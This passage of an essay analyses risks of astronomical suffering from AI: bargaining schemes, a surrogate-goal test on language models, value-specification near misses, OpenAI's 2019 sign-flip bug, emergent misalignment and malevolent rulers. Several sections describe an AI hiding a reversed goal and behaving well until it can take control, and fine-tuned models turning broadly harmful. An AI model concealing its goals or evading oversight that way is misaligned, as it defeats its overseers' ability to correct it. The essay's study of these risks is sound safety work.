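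Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use the example of Chicken, in which two players drive towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The players can't easily agree to a compromise, because each may expect the other to back down. In this version, player 2 has a third option, to concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Swerving is always better for player 2 than conceding, so player 2 won't concede without an agreement.

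Before playing, the players agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on pieces of paper and to let the two notes determine what they do in the real game. If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes in the real game and player 1 gives player 2 three of the 8 units. Each cell of the table lists player 1's payoff first, then player 2's.

| Choices | Without the agreement | With the agreement |
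|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The players therefore face the same strategic problem as before and should make the same choices, but no result is worse for either of them and most are better. They can accept the agreement without settling who would have backed down.

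The agreement doesn't prevent every crash. One way to achieve −2 for each player when both write "dare" is a lottery in which they really crash with probability 5/12 and both swerve otherwise. If a crash stands for a war that fills a galaxy with suffering, the lottery is a large improvement but still leaves a great deal of suffering. A safe Pareto improvement protects the players, and minds that one of them creates as hostages aren't players. Those minds benefit only if a player cares about them or the new arrangement happens to spare them.

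Sauerberg and Oesterheld also describe a way to avoid the crash entirely by using an outside investor. In an ordinary game of Chicken with the same payoffs but no option to concede, the players' combined payoff is −18 if both dare and 6 otherwise. They could agree never to crash in reality, and to pay the investor 24 whenever both write "dare". If each writes "dare" one time in six, the investor would receive an average of 24 × 1/36 = 2/3, and an investor who expected this might pay that much in advance. The players' expected total would then rise from 5⅓ to 6. The scheme needs binding commitments, payments that lose nothing in transfer, and an investor who can't influence the game.

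They tested several other kinds of agreement on random two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player, with payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Allowing payments between the players made safe improvements of the kind in the table much more common and larger, though random payoffs are weak evidence of which conflicts real AIs would have. In the experiments, many games also had more than one safe improvement, so the players would have to agree on which to use. Payments tended to make that choice harder by letting the players haggle over how to divide the gains. Bargaining can therefore fail at this earlier stage, leaving the players with the original game.

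Other work relaxes some of the assumptions. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers players that submit programs able to respond to each other's code. Each program first works out what would happen by default, then renegotiates if the result would be wasteful. The guarantee they study gives each player at least the payoff from the efficient outcome it likes least. In Chicken, no player does worse than if it had been the only one to swerve. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) examines how players can infer that one game is safely better than another without predicting how they would play either game.

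### A test with language models

The theory assumes that an AI will treat a threat against its surrogate goal exactly like an ordinary threat. Oesterheld and colleagues, with some funding from the Center on Long-Term Risk, tested whether language models could do this. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spend money spreading damaging rumours about a restaurant owner unless he buys a listing in its directory. In the surrogate version, the company instead threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version contains a pointless threat, to check that the models weren't giving in to every threat.

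The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario and compared how often the model gave in to each kind of threat. They tried four methods:

- telling the model in a prompt to adopt the surrogate goal;
- training GPT-3.5 on examples of the desired responses;
- splitting the task into three separate prompts, which detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary threat, and asked for a response to the translation;
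- using the same three prompts with a model specially trained to translate.

The prompts are separate because a model that knows the threat is only to burn money may refuse, since nobody would really get hurt. A model that sees only the translated threat doesn't have this reason to respond differently.

Training came closest to reproducing the models' usual responses, and the three-prompt method was a close second. Simply telling a model to adopt the goal worked much worse. But training had more side effects. In a separate set of 1,216 scenarios where someone could prevent money from burning but nobody had made a threat, training changed the models' behaviour by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points for the three-prompt method. The researchers therefore preferred the three-prompt method overall. GPT-3.5 often refused to translate the threats, which left usable results for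 only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The experiment shows that fairly simple methods can produce the intended response in short, artificial cases. It did not include a threatener that had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate or which goal to threaten, so credibility remains an open problem. The models could only give in or refuse, while a real target might call the police or run a campaign to counter the rumours. The models were also old by 2026, as the team had trained GPT-3.5 in April 2024. In early trials, some models never gave in to threats, and even strong models often gave in to pointless ones, so the researchers adjusted the models' instructions to correct this default behaviour before testing the surrogate goal.

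### Whether advanced AIs would fight at all

A sceptic can reply that sufficiently intelligent agents would avoid these problems. War wastes resources that both sides want, and AIs might be much better than states at avoiding it. They could show each other their source code, estimate who would win, and divide the resources accordingly. An AI could also make it unprofitable to threaten it by showing that it never gives in. The Center on Long-Term Risk's guide accepts that an AI would have an incentive to avoid a conflict that leaves everyone worse off, and Gloor's brief entry on warfare allows for a compromise.

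This seems a good reason to doubt that well-informed AIs would fight long wars, but it is less convincing about threats. Inspecting source code helps only if an AI can verify that its rival runs the code it shows, and the same openness makes it easier to commit to a ruthless policy. Refusing every demand deters a threatener that checks for this policy before committing, but not one that has already committed. Early AIs might also be less wise than the sceptic assumes, especially if people build them in a hurry and train them to compete.

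A low failure rate might not be enough to prevent conflict if there are many disputes. If AIs settle 99.9 percent of their disputes peacefully, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 independent disputes is about 63 percent. The disputes probably wouldn't be independent, though, since AIs that saw one dispute end badly could handle the next one differently.

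## Near misses in specifying human values

An AI could also cause enormous suffering because its makers almost succeeded in giving it good values. Suppose they want it to fill the galaxy with happy people, but the people it builds have a slight defect that makes them miserable. The AI keeps making more of them because they meet its criteria for happy people, even though their misery does nothing to further its goal.

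A near miss is dangerous because an AI with almost human values would have creating minds as one of its goals, and those minds could suffer. A paperclip maximizer would create suffering minds only as tools. Suppose a paperclip maximizer uses 0.1 percent of its resources on workers and simulations that suffer, while a near-miss AI uses 90 percent on its defective people. The near-miss AI then causes more suffering unless those people suffer less than 1/900 as much per unit of resources. These shares are invented, and the result depends on them. A paperclip protector that devoted half of its resources to suffering minds would match the near-miss AI if its minds suffered 1.8 times as much per unit of resources.

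### Where the error could enter

The idea appeared before the catalogues named it, in *The AI design space near the FAI*, a draft that a game developer had posted on an internet forum by May 2012. (FAI stands for friendly AI, an older term for an AI with goals that are good for humans.) The developer imagined an AI that loves humanity but concludes, after a chain of reasoning too long for anyone to check, that it should euthanize everyone. It releases a virus that makes people intensely happy until they die. Another AI cuts people's brains apart because the two hemispheres have slightly different preferences. These futures are horrible but may not contain much suffering. The draft's lasting contribution was the claim that a nearly friendly AI can be worse than one that nobody tried to make friendly.

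The developer supported this with a geometric analogy. A ball that just fits inside a box takes up about 52 percent of the box in three dimensions, but only about 0.25 percent in ten. If good values are the ball and the neighbouring designs are the rest of the box, then near misses outnumber successes by more as the number of independent ways to go wrong increases. The analogy gives good reason to expect many near misses. It doesn't show how likely engineers are to hit one, since they don't pick designs at random, or how many near misses involve suffering.

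Althaus explained near misses in 2014, and Tomasik described one in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, which he first published that year and kept revising. In his example, the designers want vast numbers of simulated human lives. The AI leaves out detail to save computing power, so its humans are imperfect copies of biological ones, and they develop mental disorders or go mad in alien surroundings. The AI's goal might be nearly right except in how it trades quality against quantity. If half the detail allows twice as many people, an AI that mainly values the number of people will cut the detail.

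In Gloor's 2016 "miserable creatures" scenario, a programming mistake or loophole in an AI's goal makes the conditions it specifies bad for the beings it is meant to benefit. His "black swans" come instead from faults in an AI's basic assumptions. Tomasik's essay gives an example from Bostrom. An AI that considers only universes a computer program could generate would give every other kind of universe a probability of zero, and no evidence could raise that probability. Gloor claimed only that such an AI might act in "unfortunate and unpredictable ways".

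Sotala and Gloor, who took the term "flawed realization" from Bostrom, were more concerned with an AI that learns its values from people. They point out that in Victorian London, opponents of anaesthesia in childbirth argued that it might give women "improper" sexual dreams, and considered this worse than the pain. A flawed learning process might give too much weight to a value like that, or to people's enjoyment of cruelty. The example shows that real people have ranked other values above relief from pain. However, the women giving birth may well have disagreed, and a learning process that gave their wishes their due would not make this mistake. (An AI that correctly learns bad values is a separate problem.)

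Not every flawed utopia would be an s-risk. Sotala and Gloor cite a short story by Yudkowsky about a flawed utopia, and remark that the world it describes doesn't seem to contain enormous amounts of suffering.

### SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds

In Reducing Suffering's *near miss*, Tomasik works through two cases, which he calls SignFlip and MisconfiguredMinds. He regards both as oversimplified.

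SignFlip starts with an AI that contains a perfect mathematical description of human values, V, assuming that humanity has a single coherent set of them. V assigns a number to every possible future, and the AI's task is to make that number as high as possible. Then a cosmic ray changes one bit in the AI's memory, and it starts to maximize −V, which is the same as minimizing V. Because V describes human values perfectly, the result is the worst future the AI can bring about, in which it fills every galaxy it can reach with torment, death and whatever else humans consider evil.

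Error-correcting memory would guard against the cosmic ray, but Tomasik was slightly more worried about human mistakes. He recalled college physics problems where his answer was right except for a minus sign. He also cites a case from the 2016 US presidential election, when John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, received an email that appeared to come from Google. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real. One staffer replied that it was "a legitimate email" and that Podesta should change his password immediately. The staffer later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Podesta's account was hacked as a result, whereas a correct reply or a page of gibberish would have done no harm.

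In SignFlip, a better description of human values leads to a worse future. If campaigners persuade people that insects matter and the AI's designers include this in V, the flipped AI will torment astronomical numbers of ants and cockroaches that it would otherwise have had no reason to create.

In MisconfiguredMinds, people ask the AI to create as many happy creatures as possible, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong. The creatures it makes have abnormal brains, and many live with depression, anxiety or schizophrenia. Because the suffering is a side effect, Tomasik expects far less of it per unit of resources than in SignFlip, where the AI seeks the worst possible arrangements of matter.

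Concern for animals could make this future worse too. A human has about 28 times as many neurons as a cow, so an AI might be able to simulate 28 cows for the price of one human. For someone who thinks a cow matters a tenth as much as a human, those 28 cows count as 2.8 humans. If the AI adopts that weighting and fills the universe with cows, and they turn out to be miserable, the same resources produce 2.8 times as much suffering by that person's standards. (Tomasik calls his count of neurons a crude illustration.)

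Tomasik gives no probability for either case, but we can compare what each would need. MisconfiguredMinds requires an AI that mass-produces minds and any one of many possible mistakes about what makes them happy. SignFlip requires an accurate description of human values in one place, with a sign that something can reverse while the AI's beliefs and planning still work perfectly, so SignFlip is much less likely. But if MisconfiguredMinds contained one ten-thousandth as much suffering as SignFlip, it would have to be 10,000 times as likely for the two to contribute equally to expected suffering. Tomasik had no firm opinion, but he thought SignFlip and similar, more realistic cases might be bad enough to make near misses the most dangerous outcomes even if they are quite unlikely.

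One reader of the 2012 draft objected that people aren't competent enough to get close to a friendly AI and are far more likely to build one that just kills everybody. This may be right, but by the same arithmetic, it doesn't make near misses negligible. If such an AI is 100 times as likely as a near miss, but the near miss would contain 1,000 times as much suffering, the near miss still accounts for ten times as much expected suffering.

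### When opposing suffering could backfire

Tomasik used SignFlip to ask whether people who oppose suffering should want others to share their values. He supposed that the future would by default contain about one millionth of the maximum possible suffering in the reachable universe. Values that oppose suffering could then remove at most that millionth, but if they ended up in a flipped AI, they would add almost the whole maximum.

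To see where the balance lies, call the default amount s and the probability of a flip p. Without concern for suffering, the expected amount is s. With it, and assuming that it works perfectly unless the sign flips, the expected amount is

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p.

Concern for suffering therefore does more harm than good whenever p is greater than s. On his figures, this is the case when the probability of a flip is above one in a million.

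Suffering is rare relative to what is possible, so there is little room to reduce it and enormous room to increase it. People who want more of something rare don't have this problem. If a paperclip maximizer turns into a paperclip minimizer, the universe loses only the few paperclips it would have had anyway, far fewer than it might have gained.

The arithmetic is correct, but the calculation treats concern for suffering as either completely absent or complete. Most people already think torture is bad. A flipped AI would therefore create a great deal of it even if nobody campaigned for more concern. Suppose a flipped AI would create a fraction f of the greatest possible suffering without the campaign and all of it with the campaign, and that if there is no flip, the campaign removes a fraction r of the default suffering. For small p, the campaign is harmful when

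p > rs / (1 − f).

Tomasik's version has r = 1 and f = 0. If the campaign would still remove all of the default suffering, but a flipped AI would be 99 percent as bad without it (f = 0.99), the threshold rises from one in a million to one in 10,000. But if existing values are that close to complete, the campaign may also have little left to achieve, and with r at 0.01 the threshold returns to one in a million. The conclusion therefore depends on whether a campaign adds more to the harm a flipped AI would do than to the good a working one would do. Making people care about a new kind of victim, such as insects, might add a lot to both. Persuading classical utilitarians to become negative utilitarians adds nothing to the harm because, as Tomasik notes, both views have the same worst outcome.

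The default of 10^−6 is only an example, and nobody has a good estimate. If the true figure is 10^−12, a flip probability of one in a trillion is enough, and no engineer could show that a new kind of machine is that reliable. This will not convince someone who distrusts decisions based on tiny probabilities of vast harm. People also have some control over the flip probability, since independent teams could each write a version of the AI's goal and compare them before anyone switched the AI on.

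In Reducing Suffering, Tomasik suspects that concern about suffering is quite positive, at least among people who can do further research on these puzzles, but he thinks it less clear that anyone should try to write it explicitly into an AI. Which values are safest depends on which mistake people are going to make. He jokes that SignFlip may be the only good argument for "positive utilitarianism", the view that only happiness matters, because reversing it would produce a universe without happiness but give the AI no reason to create torment. In MisconfiguredMinds, negative utilitarianism is the safest view because its supporters would never ask for a universe full of happy minds.

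People's concern for animals already backfires sometimes. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free, a practice called mercy release. Traders now trap animals to sell for release, keep them in appalling conditions, and often trap them again afterwards. This trade wouldn't exist if people didn't care about animals at all. Tomasik presumes that such concern prevents more suffering than it causes today, but he isn't sure the same will be true of an AI, because the possible harm is so much larger.

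### Alignment research and the middle ground

Tomasik reasoned that alignment research could raise the risk of a near miss if it only partly succeeded. Without any such research, the first superintelligence would be something like a paperclip maximizer, with goals too far from human values for a near miss. If researchers solved the problem perfectly, there would be no miss, so the risk is highest somewhere in between. He compared this to the Laffer curve in economics, which shows tax revenue as zero at tax rates of 0 and 100 percent and highest at some rate between them.

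A simple model gives a curve of this shape. Let a be the probability that an AI's goals end up close to human values, and c the probability that goals that close are exactly right. The probability of a near miss is a(1 − c). If research raises both together, so that a = c = x, the risk is x(1 − x), which peaks at 25 percent when x is one half. Raising x from 0.2 to 0.3 increases the risk from 16 to 21 percent, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.8 reduces the risk from 21 to 16 percent. Nobody knows where we are on the curve, and Tomasik didn't estimate it.

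But some research raises c without raising a, by making an AI's goals more accurate only once they are close to human values. This always lowers the risk, as does work that lets people correct an AI after they have built it. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik argues that the danger is greatest when safety work is good enough to bring an AI's goals close to human values but not good enough to keep humans in control. If humans keep control, they should notice the miserable people and fix the problem. He therefore thought it more useful to study how to avoid near misses than to push for more or less alignment research in general. One idea is to keep an AI's design far from any that would maximize suffering.

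The left end of the curve also looks doubtful, because an AI could get close to human values without any alignment research. Gloor said that the goals of an uncontrolled AI would probably have nothing to do with sentient beings, but he made an exception for AIs modelled on the brain. Today's language models aren't copies of brains, but they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and their developers train them to please users for commercial reasons. Stopping alignment research would therefore not guarantee an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips, and it might leave the risk of a near miss unchanged while ending efforts to reduce it.

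The curve also covers only one kind of risk. Tomasik warned that near-miss AIs may not cause the most suffering overall. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand human values well enough to avoid the worst agonies, such as being eaten alive, while a paperclip maximizer would simulate such agonies whenever they were useful. A near-miss AI might also misunderstand sentience and so create far fewer sentient beings than an AI that understood it.

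Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk uses made-up figures for the suffering that AIs would cause by routes other than near misses. They total 210 units for a typical rogue AI and about 228 for one inspired by human values. The human-inspired AI has more humane workers and experiments, but people might also use it to run violent games and other simulations for their own sake. With totals this close, even a small allowance for near misses would matter. A 1 percent chance of a near miss that caused 10,000 units would add 100. Tomasik says his analysis has "huge error bars", so the 18-unit difference means nothing by itself.

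### A sign error at OpenAI

In 2019, a small version of SignFlip happened by accident at OpenAI, as Ziegler and colleagues describe in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training language models to continue a text in a particular style, for instance with positive sentiment. People compared samples of the model's writing, a second model learned to predict their judgements, and its prediction served as the reward. Because a model trained only to maximize reward may end up writing nonsense, the researchers subtracted a penalty that grew as the model's writing drifted from the original model's. They therefore trained the model to maximize r − βK, where r is the reward, K is the drift and β sets the strength of the penalty.

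One night, a code change reversed the sign of the reward. Reversing the whole expression would have given −r + βK, which encourages the model to drift as far as possible from normal language, and the result would have been gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the two reversals cancelled for that term and the model maximized −r − βK. It learned to produce fluent English that people would rate as badly as possible.

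The researchers had told raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when it was given innocent text to continue. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. They suggested a mechanism that would let any rater halt the training, like the cord that lets any worker at a Toyota factory stop the production line.

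This is good evidence that competent people make sign errors and that a system can become very good at producing what its makers most wanted to avoid. The instruction meant to keep explicit text out led the model to produce it, much as a better V makes SignFlip worse. The case also shows why such errors are usually less dangerous than they sound. According to the researchers, reversing the reward would normally have ruined the model's writing, but this time the bug happened to reverse the penalty too, so the writing survived. The harm was some obscene text on a computer, and the model could not stop the researchers from fixing the code.

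### Emergent misalignment

In more recent experiments, a small change in training spoiled language models' behaviour much more widely. Betley and colleagues took models already trained to behave well and trained them further on examples in which an assistant writes code with security vulnerabilities. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their work, the models then wrote insecure code, but they also gave toxic and otherwise problematic answers to general questions unrelated to programming. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model for writing code.

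Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the examples presented as educational. Neither had the same effect, which they called emergent misalignment. So neither extra training on code nor insecure code as such is enough to cause the problem. The effect seems to depend on whether the examples show an assistant harming the person it is supposed to help.

One might read this as a kind of sign flip, in which a model that has learned what people consider good can also do the opposite, and narrow training in that direction changes its behaviour broadly. A less dramatic explanation is that the extra training removes some of the restraint that developers had added, and that the model could always have given the bad answers. The subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, "How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs", matches this second explanation.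 On either account, a trained model's good behaviour can be less stable than it looks.

The results support only part of the near-miss argument. They suggest that one error can have broad and unpleasant effects in a system trained on human preferences, so it is harder to assume that small mistakes will have small consequences. But giving bad answers to questions is very different from planning to minimize human values, and none of the models was trying to create large numbers of minds. The experiment also gives no estimate of how often developers would make such a mistake by accident.

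### Whether anyone would notice

The obvious objection is that people would notice such errors. No company would release a chatbot that wrote only obscenities, and nobody would let an AI fill a galaxy with people if the first hundred were begging to die. Engineers test their systems, and worse errors should be easier to find.

Correcting mistakes after they appear works well as long as people can still switch the AI off. The 2012 draft notes that software developers mostly run a program, see whether it does what they want, and then fix it, and that nobody can write even an autopilot that is safe on the first try. This method fails if the first serious mistake leaves nobody able to correct it. The researchers at OpenAI lost one night's training. If a superintelligence had used that night to take control, they would have discovered the mistake too late.

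An AI might also hide the error. A superintelligence with the goal −V would understand what its makers had intended, but it wouldn't care. It would know that they would shut it down if it showed its goal, so it would behave well until they couldn't. Gloor described similar behavior in an AI that wants only to control its own reward signal, and delays seizing it while it plans a takeover. But an AI can hide the error only if it is capable of such planning before the error happens, or at least before anyone looks. If the sign is wrong from the beginning of training, the AI will probably reveal the error while it is still too simple to pretend, as OpenAI's model did. SignFlip is therefore most dangerous if the flip comes late, after the main tests, and there are fewer ways for that to happen.

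Errors like the one in MisconfiguredMinds would be easier to overlook, even for people checking for them. An AI that has learned to recognize happiness from smiles and self-reports may build minds that smile and say they are happy regardless of what they feel. Asking the first hundred of these minds how they were would then not reveal whether they were happy.

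## AI that faithfully serves harmful human values

In the cases that Gloor called "controlled AI gone bad", the builders of the first superintelligence give it exactly the goals they intended, and those goals cause the suffering. More testing would not help, because the AI already does what its makers want. Gloor described four of these cases in a sentence or two each. The AI might care only about humans, punish a group its makers hate, maximize one good thing without regard for other people's values, or give every living person a planet or galaxy to rule without restrictions.

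### Concern for humans only

An AI that cared only about humans would treat its nonhuman workers and simulated animals much as a paperclip maximizer would. It might even be worse for animals, because people might want meat and wilderness on thousands of planets, while a paperclip maximizer would have no reason to raise cattle.

Current policy gives some support to this worry. The Center for Reducing Suffering found that intergovernmental frameworks for governing AI systematically leave out animals' interests. The few mentions of animals usually treat them as a resource for humans or as part of an ecosystem. *The real AI nightmare*, a 2024 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, considers an AI that instead takes account of any being able to feel pleasure or pain. Such an AI might abolish zoos, ban animal testing or destroy some ecosystems to reduce the suffering of wild animals. Few customers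 would buy it, so a company might deliberately build one that considers only humans.

Sotala and Gloor report a more hopeful argument from a 2017 essay by Ben West, who thought that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". Factory farming spread because it was efficient, so if growing meat from cells became cheaper, the same desire for efficiency could end it. Machines have likewise reduced the demand for forced labour. This is encouraging where the painless method is also the cheapest. If it costs slightly more, somebody has to care at least a little about the victims to choose it, and an AI that gives nonhumans no weight won't.

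But real people do care a little. Many love their dogs, and an AI that served all its owners' wishes would act on some of that concern. Gloor's argument is therefore less convincing for animals that people can see than for the software inside a mining robot, which hardly anyone has wishes about.

### Punishment of an out-group

As an example of punishment, Gloor describes an AI that religious fundamentalists build to make sinners suffer. The fundamentalists would want the suffering to be severe, which is also what an AI carrying out a threat would aim for.

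The wish to punish is not rare. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in which 11 to 14 percent of respondents in the US, the UK and Pakistan thought that, if there is no hell, humans ought to build one for the wicked. It is easy to agree with a statement in a survey, and some respondents may have had only a few murderers in mind. But according to *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, fanatics may count everyone who rejects their ideology as a wrongdoer, which would include most of humanity.

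If an AI punished a billion people for a billion years, they would endure a total of 10^18 years of torment, more than a million times the combined lifespans of everyone alive today. But the number of sinners would be limited unless the AI's makers also wanted it to create new ones. Otherwise, it would have no reason to fill galaxies with victims, so the suffering would become astronomical mainly through how long it lasted.

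In an online discussion of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, one contributor contrasted fanatics with "pure conquerors", who want power but have no reason to inflict endless suffering and might accept a compromise. In a discussion of the same paper on a different forum, another contributor objected that danger also comes from people who think their worldview is rational and benevolent, citing the killing of between 500,000 and a million people in 1965–66 with encouragement and intelligence support from Western powers. That was mass murder rather than endless punishment, but it is a good reason to look for the danger in one's own beliefs as well as other people's.

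### A benevolent maximizer in a hurry

Gloor gives classical utilitarianism as an example of a benevolent worldview going wrong. A classical utilitarian AI would prefer to avoid suffering, but it would also count every happy life it failed to create as a loss. Sotala and Gloor therefore imagined it sending out robots that suffer instead of taking the time to design ones that don't.

They put the loss from delay at 10^14 potential lives per second, citing Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003). The version of the paper on Bostrom's website gives a lower figure, over 10^13. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has 10^13 stars, and that each could support 10^10 biological humans. That makes 10^23 people at a time. If each lives for about a century, a century of delay loses 10^23 lives, and dividing by the 3.2 × 10^9 seconds in a century gives about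 3 × 10^13 lives per second. For simulated people, Bostrom estimated a loss of about 10^29 lives per second.

Even on the lower estimate, spending a week to find a painless design would mean about 2 × 10^19 fewer happy lives, so the AI would launch at once if the painful design created only 10^15 miserable lives.

Bostrom himself argued against haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. This is a good reason for people to take their time before building a superintelligence, but it would not give an AI a reason to wait if the AI was already secure and had no risk left to reduce.

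But Bostrom's long timescale means the AI would lose very little by waiting. If the colonized galaxies last a billion years, a week's delay would lose about one part in 50 billion of their value. An AI that gave even a tiny weight to other people's objections to suffering would wait.

Gloor's suggestion that a cooperative AI could avoid most instrumental suffering, at a cost of perhaps no more than 15 percent of the happiness, was a reply to this problem. To see who would accept that, suppose that the uncooperative AI creates 100 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, and the cooperative one 85 units of happiness and 0.1 of suffering. (The amounts of suffering are invented.) For a classical utilitarian, cooperation reduces the balance from 99 to 84.9. Someone who gives suffering r times as much weight as happiness should prefer cooperation if

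85 − 0.1r > 100 − r,

which is true when r is above about 17. A classical utilitarian AI would therefore need some reason beyond its own sums to cooperate, and an AI in sole charge would have nobody to bargain with. Its makers would have to build in the cooperation beforehand, perhaps in exchange for other people's support while they still needed it.

Gloor's proposals for preventing these cases mostly involve persuading people. He suggested spreading concern for animals and unfamiliar kinds of minds, promoting cooperation between people with different values, and funding whichever AI project had the best values or the best approach to cooperation.

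The values of the people who build AI have since become a public controversy. *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, claims that many influential people at AI companies are utilitarians or lean that way, and that they might risk human extinction to fill the cosmos with blissful AIs. It cites the researcher Andrew Critch's estimate that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. As in Gloor's case, a maximizer overrides what most people want, but the harm here is that happy machines replace humans, and the commentary gives no reason to expect astronomical suffering.

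At most, then, the commentary weakly supports Gloor's assumption that people with such goals might shape a superintelligence. Critch's figure is one person's estimate, and much of the other evidence consists of marriages, a shared house and common backgrounds in effective altruism, which reveal little about what anyone would program. The commentary also describes a compromise from a paper by Shulman and Bostrom, in which AIs capable of enormous happiness get 99.99 percent of all resources and humans get the rest. It presents this as proof of utilitarian priorities, but the compromise is also an example of the cooperation that Gloor wanted, since it satisfies other people's values while giving up very little happiness.

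As a remedy, AI Frontiers proposes Eigenism, a theory under which people would weight their concern for others by how closely connected they are to them. One drawback is that an AI with these values might come close to caring only about humans, since hardly anyone is connected to a worker process in a distant galaxy.

### A galaxy for everyone

Dividing the universe among everyone alive would avoid the argument over whose values an AI should serve. Gloor objected that some of the new rulers would enjoy seeing others hurt, and some might be psychopaths. Sotala and Gloor think dividing the universe this way would "practically guarantee" widespread cruelty.

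They seem right. If only one person in a million wanted to torture others, 8 billion people would include about 8,000 who did. Each person might not get a whole galaxy, since 8 billion people sharing tens of millions of galaxies would mean roughly a hundred or more people per galaxy. But if a galaxy has 100 billion stars, each person would still get hundreds of millions of them. At 10^25 minds per star, one cruel owner could use a single star to create far more victims than there have ever been humans.

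A rule against torture would leave the owners free to do nearly anything else. But to enforce it, the AI would have to inspect the computations in every territory and recognize suffering in unfamiliar minds, which nobody yet knows how to do.

### Technology that makes cruelty easier

People could also use advanced technology for cruelty without a superintelligence in charge. Sotala and Gloor imagine societies that keep criminals alive to torture them forever, or owners who repeatedly injure and heal their slaves, as in the television series *Westworld*. They also imagine huge war games full of sentient computer-controlled characters.

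Such games could exist without any sadists. In today's games, a player often kills thousands of computer-controlled opponents. If a billion people each killed 1,000 sentient opponents a week, they would kill 52 trillion a year. West accepts that the desire for efficiency could lead to such games. But players only need characters that act hurt. If a program that feels nothing can scream convincingly and is cheaper to run, developers seeking efficiency would have reason to choose it. The danger is greater if only a mind that can suffer can make a character convincing for long periods.

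Sotala and Gloor's historical evidence for deliberate cruelty includes Roman gladiator fights, animal cruelty as entertainment in the Middle Ages, and the widespread wish today to see criminals suffer. They also mention one of the Columbine school shooters, who wrote about wanting to torture people, and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which punished even "impure thoughts" with rituals amounting to torture. These examples show that cruelty can be popular and that a few people want it very badly, but not how often a future society would allow it. Sotala and Gloor acknowledge that most contemporary societies reject cruelty as entertainment.

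The paper's examples with the most victims are the Atlantic slave trade, which shipped close to 12 million Africans into slavery, and the food industry, which slaughtered about 68 billion animals in 2012 alone. In both cases, people mainly wanted labour or food, not to cause pain. This suggests that indifference is more likely than sadism to produce astronomical numbers of victims, although a sadist would probably make each victim suffer more.

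### Malevolent rulers

A sadist would be far more dangerous with a superintelligence at his command, and later researchers gave this possibility much more attention than Gloor had. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, studied people who score very high on at least some of the four traits psychologists call the Dark Tetrad: Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends), narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Althaus and Baumann think Hitler, Stalin and Mao shared such traits. Stalin, for example, gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims, and Mao enjoyed watching torture.

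Althaus and Baumann ask readers to imagine Hitler or Stalin with an AI that obeyed him and the ability to avoid death by uploading his mind to a computer. Nobody would be left to restrain him. Progress in making AI obedient would not prevent this outcome, and might make it possible.

Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that the historical evidence is weak. Historians may notice more signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm, and political instability or extremist ideology may explain the atrocities better than malevolence does. They still think a leader's personality can plausibly make a substantial difference, because some rulers of fairly autocratic states, such as Marcus Aurelius and Lee Kuan Yew, adopted relatively beneficial policies. That seems likely, but we can't tell how large the difference is from a few hand-picked rulers.

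Malevolent leaders could also contribute to astronomical suffering in other ways. They take more risks, so they might ignore warning signs and lose control of an AI. They are probably more willing to make threats and less interested in peaceful bargaining, and their AI systems might inherit these tendencies.

Althaus and Baumann want psychologists to develop tests that could keep malevolent people out of powerful positions. Existing tests mostly rely on interviews and questionnaires, which a clever person can cheat on. Most research also misses the most dangerous people, because those with enough self-control avoid both prison and therapy. Asking former colleagues might work better. But even a good test would raise many false alarms. If 1 percent of candidates are malevolent, and a test catches 99 percent of them but also flags 5 percent of the others, only about one in six people it flags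 is malevolent. An AI company might accept that error rate when choosing its leaders, but a dictator who already controls the police has no reason to take the test.

*Risks from malevolent actors*, a wiki entry on their work, mentions two further proposals. Developers could reduce malevolent traits in the environments where they train AI, and anyone who makes digital copies of human brains could choose people who score low on malevolence. 80,000 Hours, in its page of the same name, "sometimes" recommends work on the problem but notes that it has fewer known opportunities than the organization's top priorities. The Center on Long-Term Risk now studies malicious personas in language models.

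### When the flawed values are everyone's

An AI could also cause enormous suffering by serving the values of ordinary people. In *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Leighton and Veldran (2026) divide the risks into human misuse of AI, uncontrolled AI with misaligned goals, and uncontrolled AI "aligned with flawed values". An AI in the last category pursues values it took from human society, without any human directing it. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* similarly criticizes AI governance work for paying comparatively little attention to suffering.

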